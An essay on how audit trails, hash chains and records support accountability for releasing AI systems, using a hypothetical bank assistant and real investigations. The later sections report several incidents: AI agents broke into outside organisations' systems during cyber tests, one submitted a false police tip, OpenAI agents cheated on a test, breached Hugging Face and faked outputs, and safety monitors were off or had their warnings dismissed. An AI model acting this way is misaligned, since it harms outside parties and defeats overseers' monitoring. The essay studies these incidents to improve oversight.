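| Evaluation | Version 12 scores 4.4; threshold 5 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| Approval | Head of lending approves version 12 for existing customers only | 7c1e | b3d0 |
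| Deployment | Version 12 goes live | b3d0 | 29fa |

Suppose the bank launches version 12 to everybody, a new customer complains, and someone deletes the words "for existing customers only" from the approval.

1. The auditor's program hashes the altered approval together with 7c1e. It gets e648, which doesn't match the stored b3d0.
2. The forger replaces b3d0 with e648 in the approval. The deployment still gives b3d0 as its previous hash, so the program finds a mismatch there.
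3. The forger corrects the previous hash in the deployment. This changes the deployment's content, so its own hash, 29fa, is now wrong. A new hash for the deployment would break the link to whatever entry follows it, and so on to the end of the trail.

To hide one change, the forger therefore has to recompute every later entry, which a laptop can do for 10,000 short entries in less than a second.

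### Rewriting the log or cutting off its end

A hash chain reveals an edit to a single entry, but not one made by someone who can rewrite the whole log. Computing a SHA-256 hash requires no password, so the bank's administrator could alter the approval, recompute the hashes from that entry onward and produce a chain that passes every check. This is a serious weakness because the people with the strongest motive to change the record often work for the organisation that keeps it.

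Deleting the latest entries is even easier. If the administrator removes the deployment entry from the table, the evaluation and approval entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but their checking program reports only how many entries it read and where it found the first mismatch. Removing the last entries creates no mismatch, so the auditor can detect the deletion from this report only by already knowing how many entries to expect.

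The bank can fix both problems by sending hashes to an outside party. For example, it could send its latest hash to its auditor every evening. Those 64 characters reveal nothing useful about the bank's business, but they depend on the content of every earlier entry. If anybody later changes or removes one of those entries, the chain will no longer produce the hash the auditor received. The bank could also use a timestamping service or a public register of hashes. Entries made since the bank last sent a hash remain unprotected, so it should also send one after each approval and before the deployment.

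Lodged hashes also expose backdating. If an approval is dated Monday but comes after Tuesday's lodged hash in the chain, somebody added it on Tuesday evening or later. A bank could still keep two versions of the trail and lodge their hashes with different auditors, which is a good reason to publish the hashes where anyone can compare them.

Digital signatures protect against forged decisions. If the head of lending signs approvals with a private key that only she holds, an administrator can delete her approval but can't write a new one in her name. She loses this protection if she shares the key with an assistant.

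Companies that buy a ready-made audit trail should ask who has administrator rights and whether any hashes go to an outside party. Weimer and colleagues, for example, write that their risk-assessment tool has a "write-only architecture" that guarantees an immutable record, but they don't explain how it works or describe any test of it.

### False entries and missing entries

No hash can show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If a reviewer records that she read 64 replies when she read none, the chain will preserve her false statement. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the time she opened each reply.

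A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block attempts to get a model's help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there during that period. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article about the company's own August assessment, explains that a single setting, intended for internal testing, turned off both the blocking and the classifier's log. Staff who checked the log would have found no warnings, whether or not anyone had asked for something dangerous.

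The article recommends giving the log its own switch, periodically feeding the filter a known violation to see whether it raises an alarm, and comparing independent records of a system's inputs and outputs. The mortgage bank could easily compare the versions its servers have run with the deployments recorded in its trail. A version without an entry would mean that an emitter had failed or somebody had bypassed the approval process.

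### A minimum record for one certification

An audit trail can contain millions of entries and still lack the ones an auditor needs. To judge the certification of version 12, someone who wasn't present for it would need at least the following.

| Item | What the bank records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | The exact language model, prompt, tools, settings and product catalogue | The bank can't show that it released what it tested |
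| Test version | The questions, rubric and grading code, and every run, including failed ones | A lucky pass on the fifth attempt looks like a pass on the first |
| Raw results | All 800 replies with their grades | Nobody can check the 4.4 |
| Judge version | The AI judge's model and instructions, and its error rates against loan officers | A change of judge looks like a change in the assistant |
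| Threshold | The weights and the 5, with who set them, when and why | A threshold lowered after the test looks like one set before it |
| Reviewer | Her name, which replies she read and how long she had | A bare signature looks like a review |
| Reasons | Why she recommended release, why the approver agreed, and on what conditions | Nobody can distinguish judgement from habit |
| Dissent | Each objection, who raised it and how the approver answered | The decision looks unanimous |
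| Waivers | The requirement that the version failed, with reasons, conditions and an end date | A temporary exception becomes permanent |

The exact model is hard to record when another company hosts it, because the bank sees only the model's name. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish a signed reference containing hashes of the model's files, without sharing the files. The bank would still have to trust the supplier to run that model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, the numbers that define a model. The company wants to detect attackers who modify its models, but a similar check could let customers confirm that they are getting the version they tested.

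A summary of results may contain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as negative. METR considered this a significant issue. Someone with only the summary could not have noticed the error.

The record of dissent should include automatic warnings that somebody dismissed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, so some of these environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the record gives a name and a reason for every dismissal, the company can later work out how often each reviewer's dismissals were wrong, and whether the monitor raises too many false alarms.

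### Linking a threshold to a result

If the bank writes all of this as ordinary prose, an auditor has to read every file. A standard format lets programs do some of the checking. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) adapt OSCAL, a NIST format for documenting security controls. The US government requires OSCAL when it authorises cloud services. They add 16 fields for AI. Some hold the measure, the threshold and the type of comparison between them. Others hold the justification for the threshold, the criterion for accepting residual risk, a reference to any consultation with the people affected, and the risk that the check addresses.

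One of the two trials used a credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A compliance officer writes the checks in a file, and a program runs them when the engineers train the model. One check compared age groups using the ratio of their outcome rates, where 1 means the rates are equal. The ratio had to be above 0.50 and was 0.286, so the data failed. The program put the measure, the result, the threshold and the comparison in one record, marked the requirement as not satisfied, and opened a risk and a task to address it. An auditor can follow the links from the 0.286 to the threshold it missed, and then to the risk the threshold was meant to control.

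The file can also set the program to stop training when a check fails. In the trial, training went ahead, and a correction reduced the difference between men and women to 0.012. The difference between age groups remained because the correction addressed only gender. The open task keeps the remaining age difference on record, even though the finished model passed both later checks.

These links make a number easier to trace, but the number can still be wrong. The article's results table gives the gender ratio in the training data as 0.818, just above the 0.80 threshold, while the text gives it as 0.787, which would fail. Readers can check the ratio using the underlying rates in the text, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.787.

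Both rates are close to 30%, the share of bad credit risks in this dataset, so the check seems to count bad risks. The 0.80 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, which compares how often groups get a favourable outcome. If the check counted good risks instead, the ratio would be about 0.90, well above the threshold. The format can require a source for a threshold, but someone still has to check that the program measured the quantity the source describes.

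Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite no source for the much looser threshold of 0.50 for age. Their first author founded the company that makes the software, and they leave language models to future work, so there is little evidence that the approach would suit a mortgage assistant. Many of the approach's checks would transfer easily because failure rates and thresholds are numbers, but a reviewer's reasons are harder to put into a format that a program can check.

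### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems once its postponed duties take effect. The relevant articles cover different material and set different periods:

| Article | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation | Over the system's lifetime |
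| 18 | The provider keeps the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity | Until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | The provider keeps the automatic logs that are under its control | A period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |

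Ojewale and colleagues cite Article 12 in support of audit trails, but the article concerns what a system does in use, not who released it. A log that records every estimate the assistant gives could meet Article 12 without recording the approval. Article 19 only sets how long the provider must keep such logs.

Article 18 covers release decisions better because it requires providers to keep the test logs, the signed test reports and the signed declaration, which contain much of the minimum record. But the Act doesn't expressly require providers to record the approver's reasons for each release, a reviewer's dissent or the history of a threshold. These articles also don't require a hash chain or any other specific protection against tampering. The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation up to date, but a provider that overwrote the old text to do this would destroy the account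 of why it released earlier versions.

The gap between six months and ten years could hurt the couple who lost their deposit. If they complain eight months after their conversation, the bank may still have the test reports but have deleted the log that shows which version answered them. Banks have to keep these logs and documents as part of their records under financial services law, which may set a longer period. Either way, the bank should keep a permanent list of which version served which group of customers on which dates. The list would be short and need no personal data.

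### Anthropic's plan for central logs

Anthropic's policy includes a plan to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of all critical AI development activities. The company would then use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published principles for its models. In October 2024, it had planned only to centralise its main security logs.

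*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of tasks. The company's offline monitoring didn't cover the agent, and the team couldn't determine why it had deleted them because they had no logs of its actions.

Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. Its policy describes such targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company's progress updates up to 19 October 2026 cover several other goals but not this one, so outsiders can't tell whether it will meet the date. It has, however, reported that by the end of August it had extended its offline monitoring, which examines activity after the fact, to most other internal uses of agents built on its most capable models. It acknowledged that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. In October it reported that it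 now signs all internal token traffic, the pieces of text that pass through its models, and that this had already caught one rare and harmless fault.

Even if Anthropic meets the date, these logs may not show why it released a model. The published goal is to detect theft, sabotage and misbehaviour, and it doesn't mention approvals, waivers or dissent. Anthropic would hold the logs itself, so outsiders would need hashes lodged with a third party to rule out later changes. Keeping all the logs in one place makes them easier to search, but one administrator, or one AI system with the wrong permissions, could then alter many records at once.

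### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The minimum record for version 12 contains little personal data because the bank invented the 200 customers in its test. Records of real conversations include people's incomes and debts. Ojewale and colleagues recommend putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the trail, and keeping the full text elsewhere with tighter access. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, the bank can then delete the conversation, and the chain stays valid because it contains only the hash. The bank needs to add random text before hashing and delete that text along with the conversation. Otherwise, anyone who had the hash of a customer's income could hash every plausible income until one matched.

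Once the data are gone, nobody can search them for a problem discovered later. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes this conflict in discussing "zero data retention", a policy the company offers to many customers with sensitive information. Anthropic writes that offering it to all of them would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. In May 2026 the company decided against setting a new public goal on retention, but said it had begun a major project to improve its practices for certain future models.

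Detailed records can also affect how employees are managed and what they put in writing. The times at which the reviewer opened each reply help show that she did her job, but a manager could also use them to make her work faster. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers. People who expect a court to read their objections may prefer to make them by phone, so an auditor should not assume that everyone agreed just because no one recorded an objection.

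Storing certification records costs very little. If each of the 800 replies, with its question and grade, takes 5 kilobytes, one test run takes 4 megabytes, and 200 runs a year take less than a gigabyte. Logging every use of a busy system costs more and can produce millions of entries, too many to review without search software. The bank's largest expense is probably staff time spent writing reasons. It can save most of that time by requiring new reasons only for major releases and letting automatic releases of small edits refer to the approver's advance acceptance.

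Trade secrets can justify restricting who reads a record, but not leaving it incomplete. A company can show an auditor everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish a redacted version. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its Risk Reports and aims to justify each one briefly. Similarly, if an audit trail stores hashes in place of sensitive details, the bank can hand over the whole chain while withholding some of those details. The auditor can still check that no entry is missing from the sequence and count the entries whose details the bank has withheld.

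Keeping complete records also creates legal risk for the company. If the couple sue, their lawyer could use an objection that the approver overruled. A bank that keeps only favourable documents may avoid this risk, but it will also have no record of any good reasons the approver had for overruling the objection.

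## What records can establish after something has gone wrong

When a released model has harmed someone, an investigator needs to find out what happened, who decided to release the model, what those people knew, and whether their decision was reasonable. Good records usually establish what happened and who decided, but only part of what those people knew. A log can show that a reviewer opened a reply, but not how she interpreted it. The investigator also needs a standard for judging whether the decision was reasonable, and has to choose one after seeing the harm if nobody wrote one down beforehand.

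### A complaint about version 12

Suppose a nurse who is new to the bank tells the mortgage assistant that her job will take her to another city within a year. It steers her towards a mortgage with a rate fixed for five years. She takes it, sells the house eight months later and has to pay an early repayment charge of £6,000. The officer who approved the loan had checked that she could afford it, but not whether it suited her.

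The nurse's conversation took place on 3 March, when version 12 was live for new customers. That version had scored 4.4 against a threshold of 5, and 12 of its 200 test replies to invented customers had failed. The head of lending had approved it only for existing customers, and only if a loan officer phoned anyone it recommended a fixed rate to. Somebody using an engineer's account had opened it to everyone on 1 March. The trail contains no approval for that change and no record of a phone call to the nurse.

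Because the bank saved the exact configuration, the investigator can ask version 12 the nurse's question again, as long as the supplier still offers the same model. If version 12 recommends a five-year deal in 31 of 50 tries, her result wasn't a rare error, and the bank should search its logs for other customers who mentioned a move.

| Question | What the record shows | What the investigator still has to ask |
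|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Version 12 gave the advice, and usually gives it to people in her position | Whether anyone at the bank discussed the product with her without logging it |
| Who decided? | The head of lending approved one group of customers, and an engineer's account added another | Who wanted the wider launch, and who else could use that account |
| What did they know? | The reviewer opened a test reply with the same fault and described it in her notes | Whether the head of lending read those notes, and whether the engineer knew about the limit |
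| Was it reasonable? | The wider launch broke the bank's rule that an approval must cover the customers who get the version | Whether anyone had a good reason to break the rule |

The investigator should interview people before showing them the file, because someone who has just read a log may mistake its contents for their own memory.

The wider launch is easy to judge because it broke an existing rule. If the nurse had been an existing customer, the approval would have covered her, and the investigator would have to decide whether a 6% failure rate had been good enough. If the file justified the threshold by comparing the assistant with the bank's own staff, the investigator could check that comparison. If the file contained only the number 5, the investigator would have to rely on a personal opinion formed after the nurse had lost £6,000.

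### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to investigate failures involving their own models. The failures happened during tests, not after a release, but the investigators faced the same four questions.

Anthropic's main records were transcripts, which contain a model's actions and its written reasoning. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had left out a batch of tests that also had internet access. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed signs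 of internet access. The review found nothing else as serious, but that result depends on Claude's own judgement.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and none specified which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic also concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning, that these were part of the exercise. By September it thought this reasoning had been biased. Researchers had rerun one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

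The company admitted that Claude's own statements had been too weak a basis for its July conclusion. Investigators should be equally careful with an approver's written reasons, which she may have composed after she had decided.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time. Access was a mistake in the other four incidents, but here the institute could be asked to justify its decision to allow it.

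A less dramatic failure took longer to come to light. On 18 July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

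The police didn't notice the tip because it was labeled as spam and the site never forwarded it to them. It is less clear why Anthropic took so long. The company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and its large searches were for incidents as serious as the break-ins, whereas this model had filled in a public form. That may explain the late discovery, but it would not excuse any delay in telling the police afterward. To measure that delay, an outsider would need to know the date someone at Anthropic first read the transcript.

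The company disclosed the tip along with several other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the organisations' records, as the police could.

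### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

OpenAI's investigation shows more clearly how an organisation can have information that its decision-makers lack. In July, agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
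|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system | They took the system offline and fixed known faults, and tests resumed on 7 July |
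| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Matching logs from two organisations are much better evidence than one company's log, especially here, because Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had faked outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators studied.

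OpenAI had programs that read models' reasoning and raised alarms, but it had not run them on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The transcripts were good enough to reconstruct the events afterwards, but nobody read them in time because the monitors were not running.

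It is harder to establish who decided to let the test continue on 27 June. The technical report says on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which does not establish who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough.

One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and the responders saw it in June. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions fit, since some staff missed the signs and others saw them without acting. An investigator who asked only whether "the company knew" would miss this difference, which matters for deciding whether to fix the alarms or the way staff pass on what they find.

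The responders let the test continue. Under the emergency-pause rule OpenAI adopted afterwards, they would have had to stop it if the alert had counted as severe, because the alarm was real. But they didn't have that rule in June, so it would be unfair to blame them for breaking it. It is fairer to ask why OpenAI hadn't given them one. The company says that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

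OpenAI changed its explanation, as Anthropic did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. If it had kept to the first explanation, it might have repaired the servers without addressing the models' behaviour.

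### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Both companies were investigating their own machines and had reasons to doubt the records, but the British Post Office used computer records against people and doubted them far too little. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as money that the sub-postmaster who ran the branch had lost or stolen. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office had brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

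In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect expected defendants to prove there had been no loss. Fujitsu held more detailed audit data that could have helped the defendants, but the Post Office often hadn't obtained it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

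The law of evidence made these convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A defendant therefore has to find signs of a fault in a system that someone else controls.

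That presumption still appears to be the law. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence about changing it, but no replacement seems to have taken effect. Restoring the old rule in full would be burdensome, because prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone and cash register. A narrower rule could require proof only where one side controls the system and the other has a specific reason to dispute its output.

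The nurse could face the same difficulty in a civil dispute. Suppose she insists that she told the assistant about her move, but the log contains no such message. The bank can use its hash chain to show that nobody has edited the log, but the chat page may have lost her message before it reached the log. Only the bank can check whether the page has lost other customers' messages, and it should have to do so before it calls her mistaken.

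### Approval without thought, and judgement in hindsight

Sceptics of record-keeping object that a recorded approval does not prove anyone deliberated. The head of lending can write "I have weighed the risks" in five seconds. Asking for longer reasons helps less than it used to, because a language model can write a page of specific, thoughtful-sounding reasons about any file.

The objection holds for any single entry, but an investigator can compare many. If the reasons in 40 of 50 approvals are nearly identical, the approver probably wasn't thinking about each version. Actions are better evidence than wording, because an approver who asked for another test, narrowed the launch or sent a file back must have engaged with the file at least a little. A false entry still has some value, because the bank can hold its author to account for a specific untrue statement if other evidence exposes it.

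Another objection is that a careful decision can look careless once people know how it turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the precaution in advance, 24% thought the city should take it. Of those who learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

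Records can make this worse, because an investigator who knows about the nurse will search 800 replies for the one that now looks like a warning. They also allow a fairer test. The bank could give the version 12 file to experienced lending managers who don't know about the complaint, mixed with files for versions that caused no trouble, and ask which they would have released. If most would have approved version 12 for existing customers, the original approval was probably reasonable, even though it turned out badly for some people.

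The bank should also compare what happened with what the approver accepted. An approver who accepts a 6% failure rate expects about 12 bad replies in every 200. If a random sample of 200 real conversations contains 13, the risk was roughly what she accepted, and the bank needs to judge whether she should have accepted it. A count of 40 would mean the tests understated the failure rate, so the bank would need to find out whether she had reason to doubt them.

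### Whether companies will write less down

The most serious objection is that the legal risk of keeping records may lead staff to stop writing things down. This happened in the Horizon case. The judgment in *Hamilton* describes 2013 advice from Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office's outside solicitors. Clarke had heard of an instruction to destroy the minutes of a weekly call about Horizon's faults, and warned the Post Office that it had a duty to record and keep such material.

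Aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator usually does not penalize someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. A separate law keeps the conclusions of official accident investigators out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can still see the facts the investigators collected.

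The bank could protect its staff in a similar way. An engineer who realises she opened version 12 to the wrong customers could be safe from dismissal if she reports it the same day. The protection should not extend to the bank, which would still owe the nurse an explanation and probably her £6,000. Aviation's scheme also depends on NASA neither employing nor punishing the pilots, and a hotline run by the bank's own managers would lack that independence.

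Candid analysis needs more protection than basic facts do, because an investigation team may be more likely to find the causes if it can speculate about them privately. The test results, the approval and the list of customers exist whether or not anyone sues, and the law can require companies to keep them. If the approval is missing, a court can then treat its absence as a sign that nobody approved the version, which gives the company a reason to keep complete records.

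In practice, facts are hard to separate from analysis. Outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them worked on OpenAI's response to the breach. Companies often involve lawyers this way partly because it can keep findings confidential in later lawsuits. OpenAI still published a detailed technical report, but the company chose what to put in it.

### Who outside the company may read the record

OpenAI also invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate its agents' behaviour. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that three people had six days and had to rely on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident to do much of the reading. The researchers got a much fuller set of data only on their last visit.

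Even with more time, they could have answered only some of the four questions. Nearly all their data came from 7–13 July, after the warnings in May and June. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the attack, but excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. Greenblatt adds that they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm its claims. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did but couldn't judge the people who had let the test continue.

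METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The work runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigator at the mortgage bank needed most of this access, because the log alone couldn't show how often version 12 gave the nurse's advice or who had wanted the wider launch.

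Anthropic still chose METR and negotiated the terms, as OpenAI did with its investigators. Companies have some good reasons to limit access, such as customers' privacy, trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, but these usually justify redacting the published report, not keeping files from the investigator. If a regulator could order an investigation and set its scope, the company could no longer leave out its own managers' decisions.

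Different people need different parts of the record. The nurse needs the record of her own conversation, the version that answered her, the limits on its approval and the results of the bank's reruns. She doesn't need details of other customers' debts or the engineer's name. A regulator or court-appointed expert should be able to read everything, including objections and failed tests. The public can judge the bank from a summary of what failed, how many customers it affected and what the bank changed.

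Anyone blamed on the basis of a record needs fuller access, as the sub-postmasters did. If the bank blames the engineer because her account was used to open version 12 to new customers, she should be able to see every login to that account and any known faults in the software that recorded them.
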